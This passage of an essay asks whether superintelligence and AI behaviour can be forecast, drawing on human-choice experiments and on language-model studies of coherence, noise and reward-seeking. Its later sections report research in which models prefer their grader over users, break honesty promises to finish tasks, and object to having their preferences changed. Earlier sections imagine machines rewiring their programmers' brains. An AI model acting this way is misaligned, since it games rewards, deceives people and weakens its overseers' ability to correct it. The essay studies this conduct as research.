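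MacAskill's own estimate is modest. He expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how good or bad it turns out to be, to fall by about a third this century. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a forecaster's error, so the typical error would shrink by

1 − √(2/3) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. Most of the uncertainty would therefore outlast the century, even according to someone who takes lock-in seriously.

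### Machines with their own motives, or with none

Good hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge doubted that a superintelligence would be humanity's tool, since people are not the tools of rabbits. The comparison is weak here because rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want.

A superintelligence might also have no strong motives. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden argues in MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009) that an intelligence explosion needs motivation as well as intelligence. A superintelligence might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that building a smarter successor is pointless, and play video games instead. For the explosion to continue, each machine would have to want a smarter successor and make sure that the successor wanted one too.

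Boyden thinks society could end up at a "fixed point" instead. In mathematics, a fixed point of a function *f* is a number *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739, so you can predict the result without knowing the first number. A society might similarly settle into a state that keeps reproducing itself, such as one in which people watch online videos forever.

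A superintelligence that wanted very little could leave the future easier to predict than one that wanted a great deal. But Boyden's despairing machine does have preferences. The death of the sun would make its work pointless only if it wanted the results to last, and a machine with no preferences would have no reason to play video games.

### Whether a disobedient machine would be incoherent

Richard Loosemore, who expects an intelligence explosion, denies that a superintelligence would defy its makers by following their instructions too literally. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers a machine whose makers tell it to maximize human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and ignores their protests. He argues:

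1. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning is fallible, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When its programmers object to the drip, it has overwhelming evidence that the plan is the result of an error.
3. If it carries on regardless, it is treating its own conclusions as infallible.
4. So it knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were not.
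5. A machine with such a contradiction at its core would blunder in other areas too, and would never have become superintelligent.
6. Conclusion: no superintelligence would behave like this.

If this is right, Pinker was right to dismiss the flooded town, and intelligence itself would protect people from badly stated goals.

Loosemore posted a longer version as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, and a reader disputed step 2 in the discussion. If programmers try to define benevolence in code, they may write a definition, B001, that isn't what they meant. The machine may fully understand this, but it maximizes B001, and rewriting itself to pursue real benevolence would produce less B001. It can learn from the programmers' protests what they wanted, but that has no bearing on whether the drip produces B001. The machine can therefore admit that its makers made a mistake, and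 that its own reasoning is fallible, and still have no reason to stop.

Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the view his paper had refuted. The reader seems to be right, because step 2 treats a mistake in the machine's goals as a mistake in its reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a human parallel in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they haven't decided that contraceptives are abhorrent.

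Loosemore makes a better argument about Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve of its plans. He asks why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them about *that*. A rule to consult them first would block the plan if it took priority over every other goal. But engineers would have to include the rule and state it correctly, so the argument supports designing the machine carefully. It doesn't show that an intelligent machine would adopt the rule by itself.

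Engineers do not write the goals of today's language models in code. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from human writing. Gross misunderstandings are therefore less likely than in the older scenarios, but the essay adds that a model can know what a concept means without being motivated by it.

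Loosemore's remedy might also make machines harder to predict. He recommends designs in which decisions emerge from many weak constraints acting together, with no single statement of the goal that could go wrong. His working examples are people, about seven billion of them, and the irrationality objection began from the premise that people are hard to predict. A machine built this way might well be less fanatical, but nobody could read its goal and work out what it would do.

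### Machines without goals of their own

Some researchers would prefer to build machines that don't pursue goals in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes AI services that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some of these services develop better ones, so technology could improve itself as fast as Good imagined without any single machine having that as its goal.

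Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would generate theories to explain what it observed, then use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. They also suggest using it to screen the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

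If these designs work, people could predict that such a machine would not scheme to prevent a shutdown, because a shutdown would not interfere with any of its goals. They could not predict its discoveries, for the reasons Popper gave, or what people would do with its answers. A machine that only answers questions could tell one person how to cure a disease and another how to spread it. Even if it refused the second person, the effects of the cure would depend on who could afford it.

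### Known goals with unknown results

Even perfect control over a superintelligence's goals might leave people unable to foresee the result. Bostrom conceded this in 1998, giving the example of a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible.

A packing puzzle shows how this can happen with a much simpler goal. Suppose you want to fit 11 squares, each with sides of length 1, into the smallest possible larger square. They fit easily into a square with sides of length 4. Their total area is 11, so the larger square's sides must be at least √11, or about 3.32. You can therefore predict that the smallest possible side length is between 3.32 and 4. One well-known solution has sides of about 3.88 and tilts several of the small squares at about 40 degrees, an arrangement hardly anyone would guess. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goal could put limits on the result, but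 they could predict very little about how the world they would have to live in would be arranged.

Small differences between goals can also have large effects. Imagine a machine that has 100 units of resources to share equally among however many people it decides to create. Someone who gets *r* units has a happiness of √*r* − 1. If the machine maximizes total happiness, it chooses the number of people *n* that maximizes

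*n*(√(100/*n*) − 1) = 10√*n* − *n*

A machine that maximizes total happiness creates 25 people, each with 4 units of resources and a happiness of 1. One that maximizes average happiness creates a single person with all 100 units and a happiness of 9. The makers of either machine might say they had told it to make people as happy as possible. So a forecaster using the track hypothesis needs to know exactly what the creators value, and the creators may never have thought about it.

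### Goals that people state wrongly

Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features the engineers thought relevant.

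A superintelligence would have many more such options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine one that tries to cure cancer by kidnapping people to use as test subjects. Its makers wanted it to cure cancer "without doing anything bad", but they could never write down everything that phrase covers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want machines to learn people's values from examples, though they note that this has its own difficulties.

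In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky called it "a hideously bad idea" to program an AI with arbitrary goals, because the symbols that make up a goal can change their meaning. An order to serve humans gives no protection if "humans" can come to mean robots, or "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He also thought that a machine with imposed goals would keep running after its reasoning had gone wrong, and would become illogical in unforeseen ways. He wanted a machine that accepted only goals it could support by logic, so that if its reasoning failed, it would lose its goals and stop.

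This nearly reverses the irrationality objection, since it makes control a cause of irrationality. It also depended on moral questions having true answers, which a superintelligence would discover and act on. Yudkowsky admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong". According to Palladium, he recanted in about 2003, when he concluded that self-improving AI would probably lead to extinction. He then spent two decades researching how to give a machine the right goals and make them last, which Palladium considers a failure. His early warning about goals that don't mean what their authors intended has held up much better than his hope that a machine could do without such goals.

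### Goals that have to survive redesign

During an intelligence explosion, a machine would redesign itself or build successors many times, and its goals would have to survive every step. Preserving them would require what Soares and Fallenstein call *Vingean reflection*, which is reasoning reliably about a smarter agent without working out everything it will do. Under Vinge's Principle, the machine can't check all of its successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general reason to believe that the successor will pursue the same goals.

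A machine runs into trouble in formal logic if it trusts its successor on the grounds that "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". Suppose that both machines act only on what they can prove in some logical system *T*. To trust its successor's proofs, the first machine would have to prove in *T*, for any claim *P*, that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", it also proves *P*. So if *T* could prove that statement for every claim, it would prove every claim, including that every action is safe and that every action is dangerous.

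This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A machine can avoid it by building only successors that use a slightly weaker system than its own, but each generation can then prove less than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein report partial solutions and hope that reasoning with probabilities will help, though some of the same difficulties appear there.

A forecaster can settle for a low error rate instead of proof, but errors accumulate. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving the machine's goals, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survive 100 redesigns is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the original machine checks every redesign, as in MacAskill's example, and catches 99 percent of the failures, the risk per redesign falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the goals survive all 100 rises to about 99 percent.

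A good checker makes lock-in much more plausible, but the original machine is also the least intelligent in the series, and its successors may describe the world in terms it lacks. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a machine whose goal is to make diamond, which its makers define by the arrangement of its atoms. If the machine comes to model the world using quantum physics, something has to settle which parts of the new model count as atoms. Palladium makes a similar point about liberty, which Americans understood fairly clearly in the eighteenth century but which has become more ambiguous, partly through its own success. If we could consult Madison and Hamilton today, they could tell us what they meant by a citizen, but they might have no view on whether a person with a thousand digital copies should get a thousand votes.

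### Several controlled machines

Even when every machine does what its owner wants, the machines' combined behavior can surprise all the owners. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the more expensive copy eventually reached more than $23 million. A price starting at $100 would get there in about 52 rounds.

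Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this with a calculator, but each seller probably knew only their own. More intelligent programs would have detected that nobody would pay such a price, so greater rationality would have helped in this case.

In other cases, rationality makes a machine harder to predict, even when its owner controls its goals. Suppose one machine defends two equally valuable sites but can protect only one at a time, and a rival machine chooses which to attack. If the defender favors one site, the attacker can target the other, and if the attacker favors one, the defender can protect it. Each machine therefore serves its owner best by choosing at random, with equal chances. Even an observer who knew both machines' goals perfectly would have only a 50% chance of correctly predicting either machine's choice, or whether the attack would succeed.

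MacAskill thinks rival countries might be able to build machines that enforce treaties between them, if each could inspect the other's machines and confirm their goals. If defending territory were also much easier than attacking it, each side might keep what it had indefinitely. Forecasters could then predict peace between the two countries even if they could predict little about life inside either. But both governments would first have to agree to the treaty.

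### The people in control

A perfectly controlled machine is only as predictable as the people controlling it. Today, ministers, limited budgets or soldiers who refuse orders may stop a ruler from acting on a whim. A controlled superintelligence could carry out that whim immediately and competently. Control could therefore make the world less predictable by removing the obstacles that keep most whims from having much effect.

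MacAskill thinks that even a world dictator would not settle the future completely, because the dictator might later give up power or reflect and adopt different values. He thinks a dictator would be more likely to try to stay in power for good. He also thinks that whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence was created could make a lasting difference. To predict which country would dominate, a forecaster would need to know about elections, budgets and wars, as forecasters do now.

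The ability to correct a machine adds to this uncertainty. The track hypothesis requires the machine's goals to stay the same, but people who control the machine can change them. The more easily they can do this, the less forecasters can infer from its present goals about what it will be doing in 50 years. If people make the goals permanent, forecasters can rely on them, but people no longer fully control the machine and can't correct any mistakes in its goals.

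People might also decide to give up control, either all at once or one task at a time. Many decisions an AI could make fall somewhere between completing a task, such as steering a ship, and governing, such as writing a country's laws.

An AI that assigns hospital beds across a country is completing a task, but it is also deciding who gets treated first. A forecaster would have to know where people will draw the line between tasks and decisions to predict how much they will still be deciding in 2050.

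## Experiments on whether irrationality makes people unpredictable

The irrationality objection assumes that people are hard to predict because they often fail to act rationally. This is the easiest part of the objection to check, because psychologists have studied people's choices for decades. Whether irrationality makes people unpredictable depends on whether it is *bias*, which is consistent error in one direction, or *noise*, which is variation without a pattern. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes slow can still use it to tell the time, but they couldn't if its hands moved at random.

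### A bias that helps the forecaster

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. The other group read the same two programs described in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

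Suppose a forecaster has to guess each student's choice. A forecaster who assumes the students are rational, and therefore unaffected by the wording, must guess the same program for everyone, and will be right at most 53 percent of the time if the groups are equally large. A forecaster who knows about the bias will guess the certain option for the first group and the gamble for the second, and will be right 75 percent of the time.

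Some critics think people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the programs are not quite the same and the students may not have been irrational. The pattern is reliable, though. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 groups of participants and found it again, but the effect was about half as large as in the original.

### How often people reverse their own choices

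Noise is a more serious problem. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) analyzed the choices of 155 people who chose between the same pairs of gambles four times in one session. Any two of a person's answers to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 28 people answered 72 questions 12 times each over three days, and the agreement was 76.0 percent. Repeating the questions in the same order made no difference, which suggests that most of the variation came from the people themselves and not from the gamble they had just seen.

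This limits how well anyone could predict a single choice. If someone picks gamble A with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance that two of their answers agree is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For this to equal 0.807, *p* must be about 0.89 (or 0.11, if the person prefers the other gamble). So a forecaster who knew everything about the person's tendencies would still be wrong about 11 percent of the time. The highest possible accuracy is lower if the noise is concentrated in a few questions. In the extreme case, people always give the same answer to some questions and answer the rest at random, and the best forecaster is right only 81 percent of the time.

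Some of this noise may be rational, since someone who likes two gambles equally loses nothing by switching between them. In the first experiment, people were indeed more consistent when one gamble had a much higher expected value than the other.

People also became more consistent with practice, and so more predictable, but they didn't become more rational. In the first experiment, they chose the gamble with the higher expected value less often as the session went on, and more often chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Avoiding bad outcomes can be rational for someone who dislikes risk, but when Spicer and colleagues fitted an expected-utility model to each person's attitude to risk, they found no reliable increase in how well people followed it.

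### Rational and biased models of the same choices

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. In each problem, participants chose between two gambles, and at the end the experimenters paid them according to one of the gambles they had picked. The researchers fitted several models to about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest. A model was right about a problem if it favored the gamble that most participants chose.

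The expected-utility model assumes that people weigh the gambles rationally, but how much they value each payoff is estimated from the data. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to account for biases, people can also distort the probabilities, for instance by treating a small chance as larger than it is. In the mixture model, people can change strategy depending on which gambles they are comparing. The model also includes a fixed rate at which they pick a gamble that is worse in every outcome.

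| Model | What it allows | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any values for the payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Distorted probabilities as well | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | A change of strategy to suit the gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | Any pattern in the choices | 84.81% |

Allowing for bias improved the predictions, so people's departures from rationality were not pure noise. But the improvement was small. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the expected-utility model achieved about 90 percent of the neural network's improvement over that. Some of the expected-utility model's improvement came from learned values that differed for gains and losses, which many psychologists would also count as a bias.

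Majorities are easier to predict than individuals because noise averages out. If 10,000 people each independently have an 80 percent chance of choosing a gamble, the number who choose it will usually be within 80 of 8,000. The averaging fails when people copy each other, or when one decision matters far more than the rest. If a single superintelligence made most of the important decisions, there would be no large group to average over, and a million copies of it might all make the same mistake.

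A forecaster may also need to know how a choice was presented. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), participants could invest in one of two projects to raise its chance of success. A simple formula, which compared the chance of success each project would have after an investment, predicted the more popular choice in 86.8 percent of the test problems. A second group also saw the probabilities of zero, one or two successes, which they could in principle have calculated. For this group, the same formula was right only 72.7 percent of the time. A formula that also included the expected payoffs was right 82.7 percent of the time, so a forecaster who knew what this group had seen could recover most of the lost accuracy.

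### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict human behavior in general. They built a model called Centaur by further training a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments, all written out as text, included gambles, slot machines, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories. The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent by having it predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices.

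Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. They scored each model by the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialized models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.57. Centaur also predicted people well when the researchers replaced a task's story about spaceships with one about magic carpets that was not in its training data.

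In two experiments, one using Peterson and colleagues' gambles, Centaur beat the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could achieve. It could do so because the estimate ignored each person's earlier choices, which Centaur could use to infer their habits. When the researchers made it predict each answer separately, it did only about as well as the specialized models. Some of the apparent noise in a person's choices may therefore be predictable from their earlier choices.

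Critics suspected that Centaur had learned shortcuts. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's answers very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained similar models and then hid the details of what participants had seen and what feedback they had received. Without those details, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. So models of this kind seem to use the content of a task, even if Centaur relies too little on its instructions.

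Another criticism, from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), matters more for forecasting. It concerns a task in which one slot machine pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that expects players to repeat their last choice will be wrong only on the rare occasions when they switch. But if the model has to play the game by itself, it may never switch. In some runs, Centaur never switched, although it was very good at predicting players' next choices. Anyone forecasting the distant future must similarly predict a long series of choices without seeing any of them.

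Centaur can also behave in ways that no person would. The *Science* news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, reposted by Kritik Bakis, describes tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. That is a good reason to doubt that Centaur helps us understand the mind, but the premise that irrational people are unpredictable is only about prediction.

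Centaur has since helped to find theories that people can understand. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent and test theories using only choices that Centaur simulated. The best theory then predicted real people's choices in ten experiments where they chose between two products based on ratings. According to this theory, people check the most reliable rating first and stop if the difference is striking enough, but otherwise weigh all the ratings. People took these shortcuts regularly enough that the theory's predictions of the share choosing each product were typically off by only about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for a well-known older theory in which people always stop at the first rating that differs.

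### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we predict minds by assuming they are rational, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. You work out what someone ought to believe and want given their situation, then predict that they will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

Dennett imagined a woman whose husband calls to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who knew all of physics but had no concept of a mind would need an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, and would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous.

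The success of the expected-utility model is what Dennett would expect. He accepted that his method works better for broad predictions than for exact ones. You usually can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, though you may be able to predict which kinds the trader will avoid. It is least useful for predicting mistakes. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents in change. If you assumed the boy was rational, you would have predicted 13 cents.

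Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that we also predict people by assuming that they are like us, mistakes included. This seems right about the disease problem, since most readers can feel drawn to the certain option in one version and to the gamble in the other without needing a theory of framing.

### Hanson's forecast of a world of emulated people

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most ambitious forecast that relies on this likeness. Hanson assumed that the first machines to match people at most jobs would be *ems*, computer emulations of particular human brains. Since ems would think and feel much as we do, he could use ordinary economics and social science to predict how they would live. He expected most of them to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, to work most of the time for wages that barely covered the cost of running them, and to live in a few dense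 cities. He also expected a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the economy to double every month or so.

Hanson's forecast is far more detailed than Bostrom's expanding sphere, and the ems would be as irrational as we are. But the forecast depends on more than their likeness to us. Wages fall because workers are cheap to copy and employers compete, which would also happen if the workers' minds were nothing like ours, as long as they were willing to work. Hanson's confidence was limited too. He expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his assumptions held, and for at least 10 percent overall. He also thought the era might last only a year or two, and he had much less to say about what would replace it.

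### When the irrational mind is not like ours

The premise is therefore mostly wrong about people. Their biases make them harder to predict only for someone who doesn't know about the biases or how people see the choice. Noise limits predictions of a single person's choice, as it did for the random chooser in the model with *N* options, but it matters much less for a large group. Even a model that ignores most biases predicts the majority's choice fairly well.

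People are an easy case, however, because we share their biases and have records of millions of their choices. Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict other players' choices in a game. It was right 64 percent of the time about human players, but only 35 percent of the time about an artificial agent whose choices matched people's statistically. The people in the original experiment also found the agent harder to predict. This was apparently because the agent was erratic in an unfamiliar way, not because it was more erratic than a person.

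Records of one kind of behavior are also less useful for predicting another. Oh and Gobet tested their 14 models on 18 new experiments, and only three of the models did better than the best ordinary language model that had not been trained on human choices.

Irrationality could therefore make a strange mind much harder to predict than it makes a person. An observer who knows a rational mind's goals can still use Dennett's method to some extent, however alien the mind is. If the mind is irrational, neither that method nor its likeness to us helps much, and the observer has to discover its biases one at a time. A machine that learned from human writing might share some of our biases, which would make this easier. But suppose a machine overestimated every probability whose third decimal place was a 7. This bias is perfectly regular, and anyone who knew about it could correct for it, but hardly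 anyone would think to look for it.

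## Studies of whether more capable AI models are more consistent and predictable

The irrationality objection holds only if machines become more rational as they get smarter, as Omohundro expected, and end up with the goals their makers intended. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested language models of very different abilities, so we can check whether the stronger ones are more consistent and whether training gives them the intended goals.

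### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on chance and on which option comes first.

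They then tried to describe each model's answers with a utility function that allows for noise. Every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If two outcomes' averages are far apart compared with the noise, the model nearly always picks the one with the higher average. The formula can't describe a model whose preferences go in circles, like the hospital scheduler's, because if A's average is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's. A good fit is therefore a sign of coherent preferences.

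The fit improved with the models' ability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The largest models' preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes were circular less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a model that answered by tossing a coin. Stronger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, as the axioms of expected utility require, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

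Omohundro predicted this trend, but his mechanism can't explain it, because these models had not rewritten themselves and nobody had been exploiting their inconsistencies. The stronger models' utilities were also more similar to each other, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A machine that had learned mostly from its own experiments might not follow the trend.

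Averaging over the two orders also hides the inconsistency of a model that always picks whichever option comes first. Such a model would look indifferent between the options, although its answers would depend entirely on their order. A preference between A and B matters to a forecaster only if the model acts on it. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, on questions such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility a little more than 60 percent of the time. That is much better than chance, but a forecaster who always predicted the highest-utility option would still be wrong almost 40 percent of the time.

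The models had some preferences that nobody would have chosen to give them. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it might deny valuing one country's people more if asked directly. Larger models also objected more to having their preferences changed. When the researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, the larger models tended to dislike the more drastic reversals more. These are only answers to a questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues stress that they don't show models actively resisting changes. Still, the larger models were both more coherent and less willing to be corrected, while the irrationality objection depends on a superintelligence being both rational and correctable.

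### A human bias that grows with scale

Mazeika and colleagues also tested for a well-known human bias. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of between 1 and 60 months, and worked out how quickly money lost value as the delay grew. If an agent discounts the future *exponentially*, the value falls by the same proportion every month. People tend to discount *hyperbolically*, so that a sum *A* after *t* months is worth about

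*A* / (1 + *kt*)

where *k* measures impatience. GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely. Across the models that gave consistent answers, the hyperbolic formula fitted better as the models got larger, and the exponential one fitted worse.

Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans. With *k* = 0.1 per month, $1,500 in six months is worth $938 now, so the agent would rather take $1,000 immediately. If both payments are delayed by two years, the $1,500 is worth $375 now and the $1,000 is worth $294, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,500. When the two years are up, it changes its mind and takes the $1,000.

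Larger models had less circular preferences, but their discounting was closer to a pattern that many economists consider irrational. Anyone who knew the discounting formula could predict the change of mind, so it is a bias rather than noise. The change of mind is inferred from the discount curve and was not observed, because one of the options in the experiment was always $1,000 now.

### Whether mistakes become more random

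Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what happens when models get things wrong. Models, like people, can make consistent or random mistakes. The researchers split the error into these two parts,

error = bias² + variance

and defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if all the mistakes are consistent and 1 if they are all random. For most tasks they collected at least 30 answers per question, from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety.

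The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their mistakes were. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question and found much higher incoherence in the longer half of the answers, although both halves were about equally accurate. But when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length alone is therefore probably not the cause. A model may instead reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

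Model size had mixed effects on consistency. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a simpler test, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest value of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group of people ranked people, animals, organizations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the rankings reflect people's impressions.

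A model can become easier to predict even as its error-incoherence rises. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger model has 0.05 of each. Error-incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent, but the variance halves and the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10. Someone who predicted that each model would get the answer right would be wrong much less often about the larger one.

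Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Mazeika and colleagues expect stronger models to behave more like agents with a definite set of values. These conclusions conflict, but the measurements behind them are mostly compatible. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues measure preferences, which have no correct answers, and average out much of the noise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measure the noise itself, in models' mistakes on tasks that have a correct answer. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models mostly for single-letter answers, while the worst incoherence in the other study came after long reasoning. A model could easily have stable preferences and still pursue them erratically over a task with hundreds of steps. To settle the matter, someone would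 have to measure a model's preferences and then give it long tasks in which it could act on them.

If both results hold for stronger machines, the irrationality objection is somewhat weaker, even if those machines don't have strange goals. The makers might know a machine's goals and still be unable to predict whether it would succeed at any one difficult project.

Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks had clear, correct answers, so they didn't test what happens when training rewards the wrong thing. They worry that bias would then come to dominate as models improved.

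### Goals learned from the grader

Training often rewards the wrong thing. After a model has learned to predict text, its makers usually train it further by *reinforcement learning*. A grader, often an automatic one, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The makers want the model to write good code or tell the truth, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the makers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

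In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models put a grader's preferences ahead of users' by changing what the models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy then wrote code the way its own grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences first. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply be imitating what they had read.

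To check the method, the researchers trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The researchers then applied it to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. They used copies saved early and late in a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

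In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. Some documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others said the reverse.

| | Early copy broke its promise | Late copy broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
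| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

Suppose a forecaster predicts each choice, and each situation comes up equally often. A forecaster who assumes the model will do what OpenAI's leadership wants is right 42 percent of the time for the early copy and 11 percent for the late one. A forecaster who assumes it will do what the grader rewards is right 58 percent of the time for the early copy and 89 percent for the late one. So more training made the model much more predictable to someone who knew its real motive, and much less predictable to someone who relied on its makers' intentions.

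This is good evidence for part of the irrationality objection. The late copy was hard to predict mainly for people who were wrong about its goal, which it pursued quite consistently. But another part of the objection is that unintended motives might not arise, and here they grew stronger during ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues think this is because pleasing the grader works in many training environments. They doubt that more varied training would remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as high as one that shares its makers' goals.

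The results are limited because most of the tests involved programming and the size of the trend varied between them. The early copy also broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because the documents repeatedly mentioned honesty. o3's lack of safety training might also have affected the result, although the researchers suspect that standard methods would not be enough.

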